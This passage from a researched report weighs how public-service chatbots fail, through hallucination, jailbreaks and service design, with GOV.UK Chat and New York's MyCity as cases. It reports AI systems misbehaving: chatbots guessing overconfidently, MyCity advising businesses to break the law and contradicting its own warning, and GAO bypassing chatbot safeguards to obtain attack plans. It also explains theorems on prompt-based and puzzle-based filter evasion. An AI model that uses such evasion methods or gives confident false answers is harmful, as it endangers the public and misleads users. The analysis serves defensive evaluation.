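Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, so that one model can learn to answer more or less cautiously as required. They also want to change the main tests that developers compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, has moved somewhat in this direction. In the latest version of its main index, avoiding hallucinations counts for 5% of the weight and accuracy on the same set of questions counts for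 10%.

### What abstaining costs

The two sides of the dispute are compatible. The theorem on rare facts shows that a base model cannot both predict text well and never state a falsehood. A model that abstains predicts text less well, but its confidence in its own answers can still be accurate. If it is, and the model answers only when its confidence is above t, at most a fraction 1 − t of its answers will be wrong. Its deployer can then make false answers rarer by raising t, but the model will answer fewer questions.

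Suppose people ask a benefits chatbot 100 questions. The chatbot is 99% confident in its answers to 60 of them, 80% confident in 20 and 40% confident in the other 20, and its confidence matches how often it is right. The table shows the average results, and the scores in the last column include a 9-point deduction for each wrong answer.

| Rule | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
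| Always answer | 100 | 83.4 | 16.6 | −66 |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 80 | 75.4 | 4.6 | 34 |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 60 | 59.4 | 0.6 | 54 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% removes 4 wrong answers and loses 16 right ones. That is worth doing only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer probably does that much harm when the question is about immigration status, but it may not when the question is about office opening hours.

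All of this depends on the chatbot's confidence being accurate. If it were right only 85% of the time when it was 99% confident, it would answer the same 60 questions at the higher threshold but get nine wrong instead of fewer than one. The deployer could not detect the extra errors from the answers alone.

### Whether a model's confidence is reliable enough

Further training can make a model's confidence less accurate. Both of Kalai's papers reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after further training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right.

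AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures how often models answer when they should have abstained. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields including law and health. The models can't search for answers, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. An LLM judge marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

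incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave.

In the first results, from November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported rates of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Voss gives a much lower, second-hand figure of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026. According to Voss, this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the model did not achieve it by refusing to answer nearly everything.

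The wide gap between GPT-5 and Haiku supports the view that guessing depends heavily on how developers train their models. GPT-5's rate also shows that telling a model to answer only when confident is not enough to prevent guessing, since all the models had that instruction.

A low hallucination rate doesn't make the answers trustworthy either. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 got 39% of all the questions right and about 49% wrong (81% of the remaining 61%). Haiku got 16% right and about 22% wrong. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. Haiku made far fewer false statements because it answered far less often, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

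Jackson and colleagues also calculate an overall score that deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. A system that refused every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. The firm has since removed some questions and added others, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable.

Models find it especially hard to recognise the limits of their knowledge on obscure subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests them on concepts that do not exist, so any confident description must be made up. The models responded much as they did to real but rare concepts. A department could run a similar check by asking its chatbot about fictitious benefits.

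Another way to judge a model's confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support. Among other things, they checked whether the chatbots expressed uncertainty and gave materially the same answer each time.

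Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

A system can detect a chatbot's uncertainty by generating several answers to the same question and comparing them, and it can abstain if they differ. This method can't detect an outdated benefit rate if the model gives the same wrong figure every time.

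Shorter answers are not necessarily safer, because saying less helps only if the model leaves out the parts it is likely to get wrong. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about UK government services and found extremely high variance in all of them. When the researchers gave the models examples to follow, the answers became shorter but less accurate.

### Limiting the share of invalid answers

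Chance-constrained inference, a method published in February 2026, does not rely on the model's own confidence. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, has the deployer set a maximum share, ε, of invalid answers among those that users see:

P(invalid, given that the user sees it) ≤ ε

For each question, the system generates answers one at a time, and an automatic checker, called a verifier, marks each as valid or invalid. After n answers, the system calculates the share marked invalid, R, and a margin of error, r:

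r = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict, which was 5% in Mohandas's tests. If R + r is no more than ε, the system shows the user the next answer it generates. If R − r is above ε, it abstains. Otherwise it keeps generating answers, and abstains if it reaches a set maximum without a verdict. The margin r is wide enough to allow for checking the result after every answer and stopping early.

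Mohandas tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, with a limit of 40% invalid answers and at most 40 tries per question. The system approved all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. None of the answers it then showed were invalid according to the verifier.

A 40% limit is far too loose for a public service, but a tighter limit requires many more answers to each question. Even if the verifier passes every answer, the formula requires at least 17 at 40%, about 300 at 10% and about 32,000 at 1%. Less cautious statistical bounds would require fewer. Mohandas reports an average of only 9.3 answers for the easy questions, which is too few to satisfy the formula, so the tests can't have followed the published rule exactly.

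The guarantee assumes that the answers are independent. A service breaks this assumption if it always picks the most likely token or reuses stored answers.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier's accuracy. If 20% of the answers to a question are false and the verifier catches only half of them, the system will measure an error rate of about 10% and may approve a question it should have declined. Mohandas acknowledges that automatic checks may be unreliable for open-ended answers.

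A deployer with a very accurate verifier could also take the simpler option of checking each answer before showing it and discarding the invalid ones. This is most realistic when the answer has to come from a particular document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for false answers to remain in that case, because a system that can check an answer against the text can remove the mistakes.

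## The case that no safeguard holds against every determined user

Someone who wants bomb-making instructions from a chatbot will search for a request on which its safeguards fail, while someone asking about their tax wants a true answer and has no reason to look for questions it gets wrong. Many security specialists think no safeguard can withstand everyone who searches for such failures. Two groups of researchers have proved versions of this claim under certain assumptions. In 2026, US government auditors obtained attack plans from all four chatbots they tested.

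### Searching for the failure

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is an average over what people usually ask. Suppose one wording always makes a model give a forbidden answer, and only one request in ten million uses it. The average failure rate is then one in ten million, but a person who finds the wording will succeed every time.

Developers report an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to obtain a forbidden output that succeed under stated conditions. Even a low rate gives limited reassurance if a user can easily make many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The chance can be higher for real attackers, because they learn from each refusal, or lower if all their attempts fail for the same reason.

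At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Xander Davies leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) concentrates on what the team calls universal jailbreaks, which consistently get harmful and accurate help over the many requests that a serious project needs. A lesser jailbreak might produce one offensive reply. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can pass it on to people who could not have found it themselves.

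### Whether training can put a behaviour out of reach

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that users can still elicit bad behaviour from a model trained to behave badly less often. They assume that every sentence has a score for a given behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and define a model's behaviour as the average score of the sentences it writes.

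They then describe the model's output P as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Safety training can make α very small, but the argument assumes α stays above zero. It also assumes the bad part's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

The remaining premise is that the two parts produce text that is different enough to tell apart. In text that the bad part would produce, each new sentence raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of that part by more than β on average.

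A prompt then works like evidence. A language model continues the text in front of it, so a prompt that is more typical of the bad part gives that part more weight in what follows. After n such sentences, the odds of the bad part against the good one are roughly:

(α / (1 − α)) × exp(βn)

Suppose α is one in 100 million and β is 5, the bottom of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. The bad part's weight is then about 3% after three sentences, 83% after four and 99.9% after five.

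Their theorem states that for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Further safety training adds little protection because α appears only inside a logarithm. Making α 10,000 times smaller lengthens the required prompt by less than two sentences when β is 5. Generating 100 answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence. Standing instructions from the deployer help more, since under some further assumptions the prompt has to grow in proportion to their length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model, but with these numbers it would have to be a few sentences, too short for many people to explain their circumstances to a benefits service.

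The theorem depends heavily on its premises. If a model never learned how to make a weapon, no prompt can draw an accurate recipe from it, which is the reasoning behind filtering training data. The scores also apply to one sentence at a time, and a model that will write one bad sentence may not be able to write ten pages of correct instructions. Dividing a real model into a good part and a bad part is a modelling choice, and Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how well it fits to later work.

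The theorem also proves only that the prompt exists. Users have no direct access to the bad part of a commercial model, so the theorem does not establish what share of them would find the prompt or how long it would take. It applies only to a model working alone, so a separate filter could still stop the answer.

### Whether a filter can recognise every harmful request

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine that last defence. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does, and assume it runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking. The filter's builders can test prompts on the model, but the filter in use cannot see the model's internal workings. It also has to let through nearly all harmless prompts,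 which are numerous and varied.

The cryptographic premise is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little work to set but a known, large amount of work to solve. A standard example is to start with a number r, square it t times in a row, and keep only the remainder on dividing by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

The setter multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. The setter, who knows that 33 is 3 × 11, can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4 and get 2⁴ = 16 immediately. Cryptographers believe that solvers have no such shortcut when the primes are hundreds of digits long, and that adding more computers does not help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

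Ball and colleagues prove that, for any source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The malicious user hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. If the user and the model share a secret key, the result extends to every filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one slower than the model.

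A filter that reads the model's answer has more information than one that reads only the prompt. The theorem for answer filters is that for every model there is a second model, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. Ball and colleagues point out that answer filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore much less relevant to a bomb recipe in plain English. They are concerned with harm that is hard to see, such as a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain kinds of client. A public body might worry about a similar flaw in advice on which benefit claims to investigate.

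Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. But they designed the model in their main proof to make the proof work, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They proved that some possible models cannot be protected with such filters, but did not determine whether ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from users of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical. That is a good reason for caution, but we cannot use it to estimate the danger in current chatbots.

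The theorem also does not rule out filters with access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newest classifiers use a probe that reads the model's activations as it works, so the probe could in principle detect a harmful request once the model had unlocked it. This is close to what Ball and colleagues recommend, since they object to judging a model purely from outside.

Both theorems establish that a failure exists somewhere, as does the proof that every model must hallucinate on some set of questions. They don't show how often anyone reaches such a failure or how much effort it takes, so both have to be measured by experiment.

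### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 GAO tested four of the most widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned each chatbot either a bomb attack or an attack on the electricity grid, and tested each chatbot once. All four produced feasible information for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a city bomb squad commander.

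GAO is concerned that the chatbots assembled existing information into a workable plan within hours, a job that might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

In every test, the chatbot or its operator responded to GAO's prompts by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, and GAO got round these safeguards each time with commonly known methods. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

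In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, describes talks with one company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company said its model had given benign answers to about a third, refused a third, and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but GAO still got the information it was after.

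Both descriptions can be accurate. If three of 300 answers contained the dangerous material, the model handled 99% of the prompts well and the user still got a plan. The company's three categories leave little room for even three such answers. But some of the answers it counted as benign may have been harmless individually and useful to an attacker in combination. The failure rate per answer could then be close to zero while the failure rate per user was 100%. For deliberate misuse, it is therefore more informative to measure failures per user with a goal, and a tester has to judge the whole series of answers that the user collects.

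GAO tested each chatbot only once, so its results are weak evidence about any single product. A chatbot whose safeguards stopped nine in ten such testers would still have a 10% chance of failing its one test. The four results together are stronger evidence, because if each chatbot had a 50% chance of passing, all four would fail only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). It is therefore unlikely that the safeguards of spring 2026 usually stopped a capable and persistent tester. It is less clear how well they would have worked against an impulsive or unskilled person.

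### The companies' replies

The companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of security, and have improved their products since the tests. According to FedScoop, they generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that the technology cannot stop every harmful use. Anthropic said it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and layers them to improve the chances of preventing misuse.

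Layering safeguards is a reasonable way to design a system, but it only reduces the number of people who get through. The sceptics' main point, that some determined users will succeed, still stands. GAO encountered several layers, including refusals and account suspensions, and got past them all. But a test that measures only whether a skilled team can obtain a plan doesn't count the would-be attackers who gave up at the first refusal, and layers work best against those people.

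Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models. GAO's tests are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because it tested two chatbots on one scenario and two on the other, ran each only once, and did not disclose which chatbot produced which result. But its main finding, that all four gave usable information, does not depend on a comparison.

The claim that the products have improved is harder to assess from GAO's work, which describes the chatbots as they were in spring 2026. Other testers have measured how the effort needed to defeat safeguards is changing.

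### How much effort it takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In a December 2025 talk, Davies said how long the jailbreaks in such comparisons took.

| Comparison | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
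| The same model on different topics | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| The latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The team had nevertheless broken every model it had tried. Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards against particular dangers, and little of it to the models' growing intelligence. In a public competition run by the institute and the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to defeat, and differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in resistance. Because safeguards target particular dangers, a single model can be well defended against questions about biological weapons and poorly defended against almost everything else. Departments worried mainly about abusive messages or forged letters should not assume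 that a good result on weapons applies to them.

Davies calls time a rough measure. The times are for specialists with two years' practice and a stock of methods, so most people would need longer. But the ten-minute result came from an attack that was already public. Reusing a jailbreak can take far less effort than discovering one, so anyone who had read about the attack could presumably have been almost as quick.

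In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is slightly less than the seven hours of the year before, but this does not show that safeguards have weakened, because the models differed and the topics may have too.

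The most encouraging evidence comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in July of what it would cost an attacker to make four leading models, tested under the same conditions, reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but defeating those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards that consists entirely of defences some developers already use. If those defences explain the difference, the companies with weaker safeguards could close much of the gap without new research.

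A sceptic can fairly answer that the two models resisted only one organisation's attacks, and that others may have better methods and bigger budgets. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

Automated searches for jailbreaks could help either developers or attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its February goal of building a system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company compared the system with the outsiders on its biological weapons filters. A developer with such a system can find and close many gaps before release. A well-funded attacker could build one too, though the developer has the advantage of seeing the safeguards from the inside.

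### What a delay is worth

Making a safeguard harder to defeat is useful even if somebody will eventually defeat it. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people set out to misuse a model, and 900 will give up after an hour, 90 after a day, and ten after a month. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to defeat stops almost nobody, while one that takes seven hours stops the 900 but not the other 100. If one of those 100 publishes the method, many of the 900 may succeed within minutes, until the developer blocks it. How quickly the developer notices and fixes a jailbreak can therefore matter as much as how long it took to find.

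For the same reason, a count of failed attacks means little unless we know how hard the attackers tried. All 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat failed, but if most came from curious members of the public who typed one or two provocative questions, those attempts were more like the 900 than the ten.

A department also has to consider why anyone would attack its system. A person who wants a bomb recipe gains little by extracting it from a benefits chatbot when several consumer products have given similar help. The more serious risk is an attacker who wants something only the department can provide, such as another person's records or a change to a claim.

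## The case that prevention depends on the service built around the model

GOV.UK Chat cannot access anyone's tax records or change a benefit claim, so a person who defeated its safeguards could not use it to do either. The Government Digital Service achieved this through the service's design, without making the model harder to trick. People who think prevention depends mainly on the deployer want to handle other failures the same way. Anthropic has to prepare its models for almost any request, but a department knows what its users come to ask. It can limit the service to those questions, choose the documents behind the answers, restrict what the system may do, and pass difficult cases to staff.

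General-purpose models seldom limit their answers in this way. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Open Data Institute, put questions based on GOV.UK pages to 11 models, which had to answer from memory. Ten of the models declined fewer than 1% of the questions. All 11 also made more separate claims than the reference answers contained, with averages ranging from about five extra claims to nearly 17. The extra claims were not necessarily false, but each one added a chance of error.

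### One question through GOV.UK Chat

Suppose someone asks GOV.UK Chat whether they will owe capital gains tax if they give a house to their sister, a question it answered wrongly when LITRG asked. The software first searches the text for patterns typical of personal data, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The check is meant to stop private details from being stored or repeated.

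Next, a language model checks whether the question is an attempt to jailbreak the system or expose its hidden instructions. The model returns a pass or fail, according to the Government Digital Service's technical documentation page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. The question about the house should pass.

The question then reaches a router, which is also a language model. It works out what the user wants and picks a response from a fixed set. "Should I give my house to my sister?" is a request for advice, which the service does not offer, while published guidance can answer "Will I owe tax if I do?" Routing is meant to stop the system from answering questions outside its scope or guessing what an unclear question means. After some people in the first pilot got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions, the Government Digital Service added the option of asking the user to clarify.

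The system now looks for relevant guidance, which is the first half of retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, a model answers from documents fetched for the question instead of from its training alone. This is meant to prevent invented or outdated answers. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and the Government Digital Service removes those likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000. It splits these into sections and keeps the headings, so a paragraph about gifts to a spouse keeps the heading that limits it to spouses. The index updates whenever someone publishes or changes a page. A new benefit rate can reach users without anyone retraining the model, which should help with the outdated answers that Full Fact found in general chatbots.

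A separate model converts each section, and the question, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A common way to compare two such lists, q for the question and d for the document section, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

If each list had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a section at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while a section at (−4, 3) would score zero. The system finds the sections closest in meaning to the question, then adjusts the ranking to favour current and authoritative types of page over others, such as old press releases.

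A passage can be close in meaning to a question without containing the rule that applies. For example, a section on giving a house to a husband or wife is very close in meaning to a question about giving one to a sister, but the tax treatment is different. If the search returns only the section on spouses, the model may give a wrong answer based on a genuine source.

The model then writes an answer, with instructions to use only the retrieved guidance and cite the pages it used. The citations are meant to prevent unsupported statements and made-up links. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer. But these instructions are weaker than a technical barrier, because the model can still draw on what it learned in training. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist on the first pilot, told a reader of the Government Digital Service blog that the instructions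 had made the system rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

Finally, another call to a language model checks the answer. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) explains that the team added this filter because it did not believe better instructions could fix some problems that testers had found. The team chose a single check covering all the rules over a separate check for each. The single check was faster and cheaper, but its long prompt was harder to inspect and more likely to fail. The filter checks for personal data, advice on anything illegal, political rhetoric and problems of tone or quality. A false statement about capital gains tax could pass most of these tests if it were polite and neutral.

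An accurate answer depends on every step. Suppose the checks on questions let through 99% of legitimate ones, the router handles 98% of those correctly, the search finds the right guidance for 95%, the model uses it properly 97% of the time and the final filter passes 99% of good answers. The share of legitimate questions that get a good answer is then:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.885

More than one question in ten would fail, even though no single step fails more than 5% of the time. A deployer can test each step separately and work on the weakest, which is harder to do with a model that answers in one go. But the service still depends on the model. In the version DSIT describes, one model, Claude Sonnet 4, did the routing, writing and checking, so a misunderstanding at one step could easily recur at the next.

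### What the pilots found

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the figure published in March 2026. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models. Since the first pilot, the service has moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to Anthropic's Claude, so its design may account for only part of the gain. Testing the old design with the new model would help show how much each change contributed.

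The evidence comes mainly from two public pilots, one on a website and one in the GOV.UK app.

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |
| Closer study of users | 99 usability tests, 15 diaries | 12 people observed |

Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer had to be complete to count as accurate. An answer that correctly explained only two of a benefit's three conditions would count as inaccurate, even if every sentence in it were true. The 10% is therefore not a hallucination rate, and without a breakdown by severity, nobody can tell how many of those answers could have cost someone money. The figure by itself also doesn't support the claim by Ian Murray, then the responsible minister, that the chatbot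 was "much more accurate than the human context".

The chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope, but the Government Digital Service does not say whether it measured accuracy on the same questions. The share of in-scope questions that the chatbot answers accurately is therefore uncertain.

In the app survey, 33 of the 45 people whose responses the team analysed (73%) found the chatbot useful, and 29 (64%) were satisfied. With a sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 13 or 14 percentage points. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that, after the pilots, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions between a quiet release on 26 March and the official launch on 14 May, and that performance matched the recent pilot.

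None of the 508 jailbreak attempts in the pilots succeeded, but the government's own testers advised that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) acknowledges that jailbreaks had already occurred in internal testing. It argues that the risk to ordinary users is low because harmful output appears only when someone tries to force it. That argument is reasonable for a system that can only talk about published guidance. It would be less reassuring for the systems the service is now experimenting with, which would carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because a jailbreak could then lead to an action as well as an offensive reply.

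### What a wrong tax answer could cost

LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat with common tax questions in May 2026. Some answers were good. When LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly said that this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income, noted that other factors might still require a return, and explained how else the tax authority collects the tax. LITRG called the response comprehensive and useful. But the chatbot wrongly answered a question about giving a house to a sister, an error that could be expensive for anyone who relied on it.

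Suppose a landlord relies on that answer and gives a sister a rented flat that cost £150,000 and is now worth £250,000. The law generally treats the gift as a sale at market value, so the landlord has a taxable gain of £100,000 despite receiving no money. At 24%, ignoring allowances and costs, the tax is £24,000.

The landlord would have owed this tax even if the chatbot had answered correctly. But the wrong answer takes away the chance to make a different decision, such as keeping the flat or setting money aside for the tax before the gift. It may also lead to penalties and interest if the landlord doesn't report the gain, and the landlord can no longer sell the flat to pay the bill. The same false answer could be harmless to someone giving away a property that had always been their only home, because there would usually be no tax to pay.

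LITRG reminds users that they remain responsible for complying with tax rules, and suggests taking screenshots of the chatbot's answers. According to DSIT's record, there is no appeal process because the tool neither makes nor assists decisions. That is true of official decisions, but the landlord in this example used the answer to make a private decision.

The service protects against such mistakes mainly by encouraging users to check its answers. Every answer links to its sources, and one of the three opening screens warns that AI can make mistakes. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) calls the risk of inaccuracy "small" and "unavoidable". The Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users in earlier research thought they could spot any errors. After the team redesigned the warnings, the share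 of participants who understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate rose to just under 80%. Those who still did not understand had the least reason to follow the links.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City also based its chatbot on official information, but the results were much worse. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules, using Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 journalists found that it was telling businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that it said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. Quartz pointed out that the city's website said discrimination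 against tenants on rental assistance had been illegal since 2008. The city had published the correct rule, but the chatbot failed to find or use it.

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and a spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers. The city added warnings to the chatbot's page, telling visitors to check the links and not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, contradicting the new warning.

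The two governments also tested their chatbots differently. The Government Digital Service tested its first version in five phases, starting with its own staff and ending with 1,000 invited users. It found that answers fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK required, and continued testing for more than two years before releasing the chatbot in the app. New York opened its chatbot to the public as a "beta" and expected it to improve in use. When auditors later asked about testing, the city gave them a one-page summary of a test from 2023. People who emphasise the service around the model consider this difference in preparation more important than the chatbots' shared use of official pages.

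The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's chatbot was still unreliable two years after launch. It could refuse a question about business waste and then answer the same question in detail. The city claimed accuracy above 95%, but it had divided by the number of question-and-answer records instead of the number of questions users asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The city had also left out responses it had marked "Room for Improvement", whereas GOV.UK Chat's assessors count an incomplete answer as inaccurate. The two chatbots' similar percentages therefore do not show that they performed equally well.

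User feedback is equally uncertain. Of the 70 people who rated answers in July and August 2025, 50 gave negative ratings. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the city preferred to divide the negative ratings by all responses, which gave about 2%. The city's method counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure is based on ratings for about 3% of the questions asked, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

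In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Mamdani said it cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down. Money and a change of administration influenced the decision, but Mamdani's team had found the chatbot through reporting on its illegal advice.

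### Unanswered questions and partial answers

Critics of narrowing argue that it often replaces one failure with another. After the first reports, New York appeared to limit the questions its chatbot would answer. The Comptroller's auditors later found that it refused questions it should have answered, about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, with the explanation that it only knew about New York City government topics. It gave no useful response to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. The auditors warned that such failures could most affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

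GOV.UK Chat has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it does not answer 12% of questions within its scope. Some people in the pilots wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information, and the chatbot cannot yet transfer them to one. The argument for careful service design depends heavily on handing difficult cases to people, but for now users with such cases have to find the right helpline themselves, even though one aim of the chatbot was to reduce calls to those helplines.

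People who get a refusal at least know that they need to look elsewhere. A partial answer can also make this clear if it opens with what it leaves out, but otherwise readers may not notice that an exception is missing. The Public Sector Network, an organisation for government staff, warns that an answer can draw on authoritative guidance, express it clearly and "still be unsafe to act on". GOV.UK Chat's answer to the pensioner about the winter fuel payment was unsafe in this way because it gave a firm no before mentioning the income threshold.

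Better design could prevent some of these answers. The chatbot can already ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but the pensioner's question looks clear to anyone who doesn't know that the test is total taxable income. The router handles the question before the system retrieves the guidance containing this rule. The designers would need to add another check after retrieval, so that the chatbot asks for any missing facts, such as the pensioner's other income, before the model writes its answer.

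## The case for a fixed limit on risk, set before use

A chatbot will give some wrong answers however carefully a department designs it. Before anyone uses a system, safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power decide how much of this residual risk is tolerable. The builder must then produce evidence that the system stays within that limit. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

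Supporters of this approach want a limit on risk to be set before an AI system is used, because they worry that an organisation that has already paid for a system will accept whatever failure rate it turns out to have. Two years after launching its chatbot, New York City was still arguing with its auditors about how to calculate the chatbot's accuracy. If the city had chosen a limit and a method of calculation before launch, the auditors could have used them to check the results.

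### Edwards v National Coal Board and ALARP

The best-known British version of this approach comes from coal mining. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of underground roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a case summary, an owner could escape liability for a breach only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

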